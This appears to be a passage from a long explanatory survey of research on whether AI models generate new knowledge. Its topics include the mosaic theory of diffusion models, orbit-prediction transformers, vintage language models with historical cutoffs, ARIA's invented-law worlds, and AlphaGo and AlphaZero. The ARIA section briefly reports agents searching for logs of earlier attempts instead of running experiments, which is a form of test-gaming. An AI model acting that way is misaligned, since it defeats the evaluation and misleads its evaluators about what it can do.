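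Real networks produce new images because they fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters everywhere. This restricts the network in two ways. It adjusts each pixel using only a patch of the image around it (locality), and it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch appears (equivariance).

The researchers calculated the best estimate that a network could make under these restrictions. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of whole training images. Adding locality means each patch can move towards a different training patch, from any position in any image. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that most closely resembles its surroundings.

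The simplest case is a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With patches of three by three pixels, the model can output an image if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. A single black pixel on white fails this test, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. A black stripe two pixels wide passes, because each black pixel has six black pixels in its patch, counting itself. The model can therefore draw stripes and many other patterns, although neither training image contains a pattern. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with image size.

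To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They measured agreement with *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. For one type of convolutional network, the median was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four standard sets of small images, including faces and handwritten digits. They had first fitted the formula's patch size to the trained networks, but the formula needed no other training.

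The theory also explains a familiar fault in AI images, such as the three-legged trousers sometimes drawn by networks trained on pictures of clothing. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop independently. The formula produced the same errors as the networks when given the same noise.

Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For a network with attention, the median *r*² over 100 images was 0.77. A formula that can only copy training images scored 0.48, so this result is weaker than it may seem. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a recognisable object against a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how attention does this.

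*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) looked for locality in SDXL, a large model that makes images from text. The model adjusted each pixel based mainly on nearby pixels, especially when little noise remained, but the effect of the prompt was not local in the same way. The mosaic theory may therefore explain much of the detail in such a model's images but less of how the model combines the objects in a prompt. Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a rival account in which locality emerges from the statistics of the images.

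Where the theory applies, it gives an exact meaning to the claim that models only recombine their training data. The parts are patches of training images, and the rule for joining them is explicit, so one can check whether an output follows it. The convolutional networks' outputs mostly do, which makes them a clear case of what Boden calls combinational creativity.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

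A model could also learn something only implicit in its data, such as a scientific law. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would make the same advance.

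Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had already learned the law should need only a few examples. But when the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

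The researchers also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time, so the search method was adequate.

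A model may learn only as much as its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. They trained networks to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board from the moves played so far. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for predicting a legal move, but not for counting each player's discs.

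Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a model cannot calculate distances or forces without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

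With 100 past positions, the model's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they give the planet's velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes. If a planet's coordinate goes from 10 to 12, it will reach 14 at constant velocity, and any difference from 14 is due to the force. A model with only two positions has to work out this difference because it can't just continue the curve, as a model with 100 can.

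The models given more past positions made more accurate predictions, so selecting models for accuracy would have favoured Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. Their task was also easier, since each example had only one planet and the strength of gravity was always the same. They conclude that a transformer can learn to represent Newton's force under suitable restrictions, but acknowledge that an autonomous AI physicist would also need a way to find such a law in its own internal activity and write it down.

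## Testing models on knowledge withheld from them

Researchers can use real human writing instead of inventing a small world. They train a model only on material from before a discovery and see whether it arrives at the same result. They know the right answer and that at least one person reached it from what was available at the time. If the model reaches it too, it cannot have copied it unless later material slipped into its training data.

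### The 1911 test and the Einstein Test

The best-known test of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested giving a system everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. It would also test Zahavy's argument that a language model with Einstein's knowledge could not have invented the theory.

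The Einstein Test is a fuller procedure in which developers submit their system and a committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has never seen. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough, and the system may learn only from that. Testers explain the problems that scientists faced at the time. The system can request experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results of any that were possible in that period. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. Access to experiments matters because Farrell and colleagues mainly object that language models cannot find things out for themselves.

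The testers' explanation could give away the answer. Physicists in 1911 had many unsolved problems, and a tester who knows relativity may mention only the ones that turned out to matter. Asking the model whether there is a deeper meaning in the fact that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate would already give it part of Einstein's idea. The test's designers warn against such hints, but they leave the exact rules, including how many discoveries a system must reproduce to pass, to historians, scientists and AI experts.

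### A model trained on text from before 1931

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In April 2026 they knew of no larger vintage model, and they hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. Five months later, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still counted talkie among the largest.

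Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on inventions that came after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In a more modest early test, they checked whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. They used problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and included some Python functions in each prompt as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than modern models with the same design trained on web pages that include code, but they improved slowly but steadily with scale.

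Every correct solution by a vintage model was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts can succeed with very little understanding, since making the right change in only 3% of attempts gives it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Comparing how often it made the right change with how often it made wrong changes of the same size would give better evidence.

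To see how much training on old text lowers talkie's performance, the researchers also trained a model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. On average, talkie scored lower on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

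Poor transcription may explain much of the remaining gap. The software that converts scanned pages into text often garbles them. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would expose the model to knowledge it is meant to lack. The twin comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the text's date from the effect of its quality.

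Talkie has some information about events after its training cutoff, although Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination "by construction". When they asked a talkie model who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The version with 13 billion weights also has details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The researchers had filtered the training text for anachronistic word sequences, but such filters miss some misdated books and some old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

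How much a leak matters depends on the test. A footnote about the United Nations would not help a model learn Python, but a single page from a later physics textbook could contain the answer to the 1911 test.

### Checking that a cutoff holds

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports two checks on several vintage models, including the team's own TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Both checks use 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines.

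The first check measures how much a description of each event surprises a model. If the model gives the description a probability *p*, and the description is *n* bytes long (a byte is roughly one letter), the surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂(*p*)/*n*

A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. The vintage models' average surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and was higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model probably trained on text about the whole period, average surprise stayed level or fell slightly.

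An average over many events can hide a few leaks, so Luo and colleagues also questioned the models about individual events. They used the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly, and Gemini also graded the answers. Correct answers count as knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff and as leaks if it happened later. The table shows the results for models tuned for conversation, and it counts any answer with correct information about the event, even if the year was wrong. The last column shows the base models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

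| Vintage model | Weights | Training text | Correct on events before cutoff | Correct on events after cutoff | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | before 1931 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | before 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |

Low scores on later events don't rule out leaks, because the models also fail on most of the earlier events, many of which their training text must cover. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events at the same 20.3% rate as earlier ones, its 0.6% score on later events implies leaks about roughly 3% of them (0.6/20.3). This estimate is rough because some correct answers may be guesses from the wording of the question. When Gemini counted answers as correct only if they also had the right year, talkie scored 34.5% on earlier events and zero on later ones,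 even though its developers had already found some knowledge of postwar Germany in it.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text published before 1914.

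Post-training can introduce modern influence even if the original training text has none. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to converse with it. After similar training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the list format of modern web articles. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, accepting a training response only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", occurred in a source passage from before 1914. But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

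### What a weak model's failure can prove

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at the 1911 test. The project produced GPT-1900, which scored 23.9% in school science, as the table shows. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. If a model at this level fails to find relativity, that is not evidence that language models in general could not find it.

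The larger vintage models do better but are still weak. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with under a third as many weights as talkie, scored 51.6% on the same questions. Unfamiliar modern English explains part of the difference. In a test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% when Luo and colleagues used old-fashioned settings and prose, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still 14 points higher than TypewriterLM's.

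A failure would be more informative if the model could already do the physics of its own time. Before testing it on relativity, researchers could give it problems in mechanics and electromagnetism from textbooks of the period. If it solved those but did not find relativity, the difficulty would more likely lie in the step to the new theory. The science scores suggest that none of the three models in the table would solve the textbook problems.

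More data would help, but the amount of old text is limited. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about 4% as many as in Olmo 3's pre-training mix. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Models that have since solved open problems in mathematics are far more capable.

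An apparent success would also need careful checking. According to Luo and colleagues, modern language models freely wrote the responses that GPT-1900 learned from in post-training, so an idea that looks ahead of its time may have come from those models. The grading can also be too generous. A model that writes hundreds of vague answers about light will probably write a few that resemble quantum theory, and a judge with hindsight, whether a person or a modern model, will notice those few. One safeguard would be to have the vintage model derive a number that the judges can check, such as the angle by which starlight bends near the Sun.

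### Invented laws of nature

Modern models are much better at physics, but they have already read about relativity. Yakura and colleagues point out that a modern model told to answer as if from an earlier date may still use later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing laws of nature that no model has read about.

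*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes five virtual worlds that the British funding agency built to test models on knowledge withheld from them. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A system called Albert, built around a language model, explores a world with three to six simulated instruments. It proposes hypotheses, picks one to test and runs an experiment, repeating this for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory.

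Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, and there were some rules in those worlds that it didn't find with any model. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

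These results suggest that language models can do more than repeat or simply extend what they have read. A rule that exists only in ARIA's simulator cannot have been in the training data, so Albert had to find it by experiment. Outsiders cannot judge how closely the rules resemble known laws, because ARIA keeps them secret so that they do not end up in future training data. ARIA itself warns that worlds designed with help from language models may favour such models.

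The scoring is also generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A system with a 50% chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 per run on average, but its best run out of three would average 3.4. ARIA also did not deduct points for wrong rules, so a system could raise its score by submitting many guesses. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA had to block their access.

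Checking a theory against known hidden rules has an advantage over checking whether it is consistent with itself, because a theory can be self-consistent and still contain no information about its subject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. A simplified description of a physical system is supposed to predict its own future. The researchers tried a description that replaces every state with zero. It correctly predicts that zero will stay zero, and it passed this requirement for 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. It failed every time when the researchers also required it to preserve measurements chosen in advance.

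### Parallel worlds and disguised history

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) studied where models go wrong in unfamiliar physics. In the simplest of three worlds, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of mass times acceleration (*F* = *ma*). A steady push therefore produces a steady speed, and a body stops as soon as the push ends. The models received 12 observations in everyday language and had to explain them with rules that didn't use words such as "acceleration", "mass" or "friction". They then had to state the rules precisely, predict outcomes in new situations and review their own work. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier written answers.

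Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and six of the 15 passed. This understates how often the models understood the world, because Zhang also required a compact and well-organised set of rules. Nine attempts got the physics right, including all five by GPT-5.5, three of which failed for poor organisation. Gemini failed at the first stage in four of its five attempts, each time by returning to Newton's *F* = *ma*. This is direct evidence that training data can lead a model to depart from what it observes.

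However, human writing does describe motion similar to *F* = *mv*. For example, a small object pushed through a very thick liquid also moves at a speed proportional to the force and stops almost at once when the push ends. A model could have adapted what it knew about such cases.

In Zhang's hardest world, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. None of the 15 attempts passed. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with ordinary physics. For example, in ordinary physics a pendulum's period (the time of one full swing) is proportional to the square root of its length, so a pendulum that is 1% shorter has a period about 0.5% shorter. In this world, the length and the period both fall by 1% each second, so a model has to give up the standard textbook relation to get the right answer.

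The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In each of the three worlds, when an attempt contained an error, the model's review found none at least two thirds of the time. The comparison between models is uncertain because each made only five attempts. Some failures may also reflect wording more than physics, since a model failed if it used a banned word, even to say that the concept did not apply.

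Zhang's remaining world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy bodies fall faster than light ones and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The prompts never named Aristotle. The models' training data describes this theory many times, nearly always as wrong, so the models had to apply it despite that training. Again, six of 15 attempts passed.

Researchers could disguise a historical discovery in the same way, by removing names and dates from the evidence that was available before the discovery. But a modern model may recognise the episode from the evidence itself. For example, it could identify an unnamed planet as Mercury because the planet's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, so a correct answer could be a memory of Einstein's solution. A modern model's failure would be more informative than a vintage model's, because vintage models lack the general ability that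 modern ones have.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest using invented worlds and historical tests together to interpret a lack of progress in real physics. If AI systems can find simple theories in invented worlds and rediscover old theories of real physics, but produce no new theory comparable to relativity, the reason might be that the remaining laws are too complex or too hard to test, rather than that the systems are weak.

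### Research questions and later papers

A system can also show foresight by writing a good research question before scientists settle it. Mao (2026) tests this in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*. A system writes questions from papers published before a cutoff, and nobody may change them afterwards. A judge then reads later papers and decides whether scientists answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it themselves or ignored it. The judge also records whether the later papers refuted an assumption behind the question.

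Mao tried this kind of test on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. One question, based on papers from before 2021, was whether the very low amount of water reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or a product of how astronomers had analysed the data. By 2025, three independent analyses had found a normal amount of water. The question may not show foresight, because the system that wrote it used language models trained after 2020, and their training data may have included the correction.

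To separate memory from foresight, Mao compared several ways of writing questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed questions. In the second, a simple program without a language model looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same planet or star, such as one that reported water and one that found none. GPT-4.1 then put each disagreement into words. In the third, a fixed template did the wording. As a baseline, Mao also put randomly chosen claims into a template. With a cutoff at the end of 2020 and 125 questions from each method, the results were:

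| How the questions were written | Later papers engaged with it | Answered | Assumption refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Disagreements, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random claims, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's own questions were mostly too broad to settle. Only 5% named a particular object, compared with 95% of those it wrote from disagreements. Almost any active field will produce papers relevant to a broad question, so the 96% does not show foresight.

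Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so it could have included the later papers used for the first three cutoffs, but not the 2025 and 2026 papers used for the last. If the model's questions had depended on memorized answers, fewer of them should have had answers after the last cutoff. The share with answers was 14.7% for the first three cutoffs together and 16.0% for the last. For questions based on disagreements and worded by GPT-4.1, later papers refuted an assumption about 10% of the time both before and after the end of the training data.

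Memory of later papers therefore does not seem to explain these results, though the evidence is thin. The last cutoff had only 50 questions per method, so 16% is eight questions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29%. The language model also had a limited role. A simple program found disagreements that were already in papers people had written, and GPT-4.1 turned them into sharp questions.

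The judging is a larger weakness. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, and when Mao gave it papers that belonged to a different question, it still rated them as engaging with the question in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for the right papers. Two people who independently judged 90 questions had an agreement of only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the judge. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, because two other language models that judged a smaller sample either agreed with it or found no difference.

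Mao has also published 200 questions that models wrote by August 2026, to be compared with papers that appear between 2027 and 2030. The models could not have read those papers, so leakage is impossible, but the results will take years.

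## Game-playing programs taught by humans and by themselves

A board game produces a winner within hours, while forecasts about future science can take years to check. Games also allow an unusually direct test of what human examples contribute, because Google DeepMind has built one strong Go program that started from records of human play and another that trained without any. The self-taught program must have found any moves it shares with people independently, and a match can show whether its different moves are any good.

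In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's developers first trained the program on thousands of games played by human experts and then had it play thousands more against versions of itself. It had two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network predicted who would win from a given position.

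AlphaGo combined these networks with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game in a long series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*/(1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number of those that took the move, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates the average for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move that the simulations took most often.

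The second term lets the search try moves to which the policy network gives a low probability. Suppose *c* is 1 and 10,000 simulations have passed through an even position. A move with a probability of 30% that 9,000 of them have chosen gets a bonus of 0.3 × 100/9,001, or about 0.003. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. If both moves' averages are zero, the search picks the untried one. If the resulting position looks good, the move's average rises and later simulations return to it.

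### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Early in a game, professionals mostly play on the third and fourth lines, because pressing down on an opponent from the fifth line, as this move did, lets the opponent secure a lot of territory along the side.

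The move puzzled the commentators and, at first, Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. After about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already played. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine, but the move changed his mind, and he called the program creative.

Gigaom's *AI Minute* reports that the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 was 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would therefore almost never have chosen it. The chess model that outplayed its weaker teachers could not have found such a move either, because it always chose their most common one. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value for the program to choose it despite such a low probability. Much of that estimate came from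 the value network, which had learned from the program's games against itself.

Strictly speaking, the move was within the range of human play, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 is above zero. The main novelty was AlphaGo's high rating of a move that went against professional convention.

### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play, so one cannot tell from move 37 how much the human games helped. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It began with random weights and used a single network to output both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner.

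AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds before each move. The rules determined the winner of each game. Training then moved the network's probability for each move towards the share of simulations that had chosen it. For example, if the network gave a move 5% and 40% of the simulations chose it, training raised the 5%. Training also moved the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

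This loop needs no human examples because a network plays better with search than without it, so it can improve by imitating its own play with search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final program rated 5,185 with search and its network alone rated 3,055.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The score does not isolate the effect of removing human data, because the network's design had changed too. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that two of the design changes each added about 600 Elo points.

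AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since Master also used hand-made descriptions of positions and an older way of evaluating them. But it shows that a program can learn to play better without human games than the best earlier program did with them.

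### Human patterns found and dropped

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network of the same size and 51.3% for the larger one. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

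The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different strategy. It still had much in common with people. Although it had never seen a human game, it chose the professional's move about half the time, out of up to 361 points on the board. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to human mistakes that a stronger player would not repeat. The human-trained network was at a disadvantage in the matches because it had learned from amateur games. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The human-trained network did better according to the text, but it has the larger error in a table.

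AlphaGo Zero's opening moves partly matched human play and partly departed from it. Over centuries, Go players have worked out standard sequences for the corners, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found five common ones during its three days of training. After 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one, and after 47 hours it was one that professionals often play. Later it came to prefer a previously unknown variation. It also learned some things in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

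The rediscovered joseki are evidence that some human conventions reflect the game and not just tradition. The later change to other sequences is weaker evidence that the human versions are inferior, because two equally good sequences could replace each other by chance during training. If people played better after learning what a program had found, that would be stronger evidence that the discovery was useful.

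### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero applies the same method to chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have.

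The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, picked different moves. They used these positions because the ideas that matter in them are likely to be advanced. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search selected with lines it had explored but not selected. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity along which the selected line scored higher than the others at every step. The method favours directions that involve few of the network's units. Each such direction is a candidate concept, a possible reason for preferring one plan to another.

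Many candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then had to find the best moves in others. Training on a useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

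The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, about 5% fewer. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

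"Novel" here means less well represented in AlphaZero's encodings of a sample of human games than in its encodings of its own games. Some difference is to be expected anyway, because the network was trained on AlphaZero's games and may encode them in more detail. Passing the filter does not prove that no person ever had the idea.

One surviving concept was surprising because it combined two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, for a slow, long-term advantage. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, the weakness allows White to give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.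 In Boden's terms, the concept is combination or exploration within the rules of chess.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, with no description of the ideas behind them. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and attempted new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

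| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but the count of rises and falls is weaker evidence of improvement. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

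The players may also have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look for strange moves in every puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. Teaching other grandmasters with unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this, as the random positions did for the student network. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

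### How Go professionals changed

Professional Go provides much more evidence. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to compare each move with the best alternative. They measured a game's novelty by how soon it departed from every earlier game in the data.

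The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from precedent earlier in the game. Before the change, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, compared with about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Several results suggest that players did not improve only by memorising the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, where memorising the right reply is practically impossible because 99% of games are already unlike any earlier one by move 21. Players also got better at replying to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendation.

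The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it cannot rule out other causes. Still, the timing makes AI the most likely cause, and the improvement in unfamiliar positions suggests that players learned general ideas. As they did so, they adopted some of the ways of playing that had set the programs apart from people.

### From games to an "era of experience"

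David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect the same approach to succeed far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot produce new theorems or technologies, because these are not in the human record. They predict that AI agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data in today's systems. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

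Silver and Sutton argue that if a human expert judges an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent cannot learn strategies that the expert undervalues. For example, a panel of professional Go players asked to grade AlphaGo's Move 37 on the spot might well have marked it down. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards based on measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant or a material's strength for a scientific one.

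Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a mathematics system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This supports the claim only for problems where a computer can recognise a correct answer, a condition that also matters when developers train language models by reward.

Go is exceptionally well suited to programs that teach themselves. Its rules are fixed and completely known, so a program can calculate exactly which position follows from each move. Both players see the whole board, and every finished game has a definite result. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but its developers gave it the rules, the scoring system and the board's symmetries. Silver and colleagues wrote that their method applies most directly to games of this type. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents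 of this kind did not move from closed simulations to open-ended reality. Sans, in the blog post *Entry #3*, accuses them of dismissing profound challenges.

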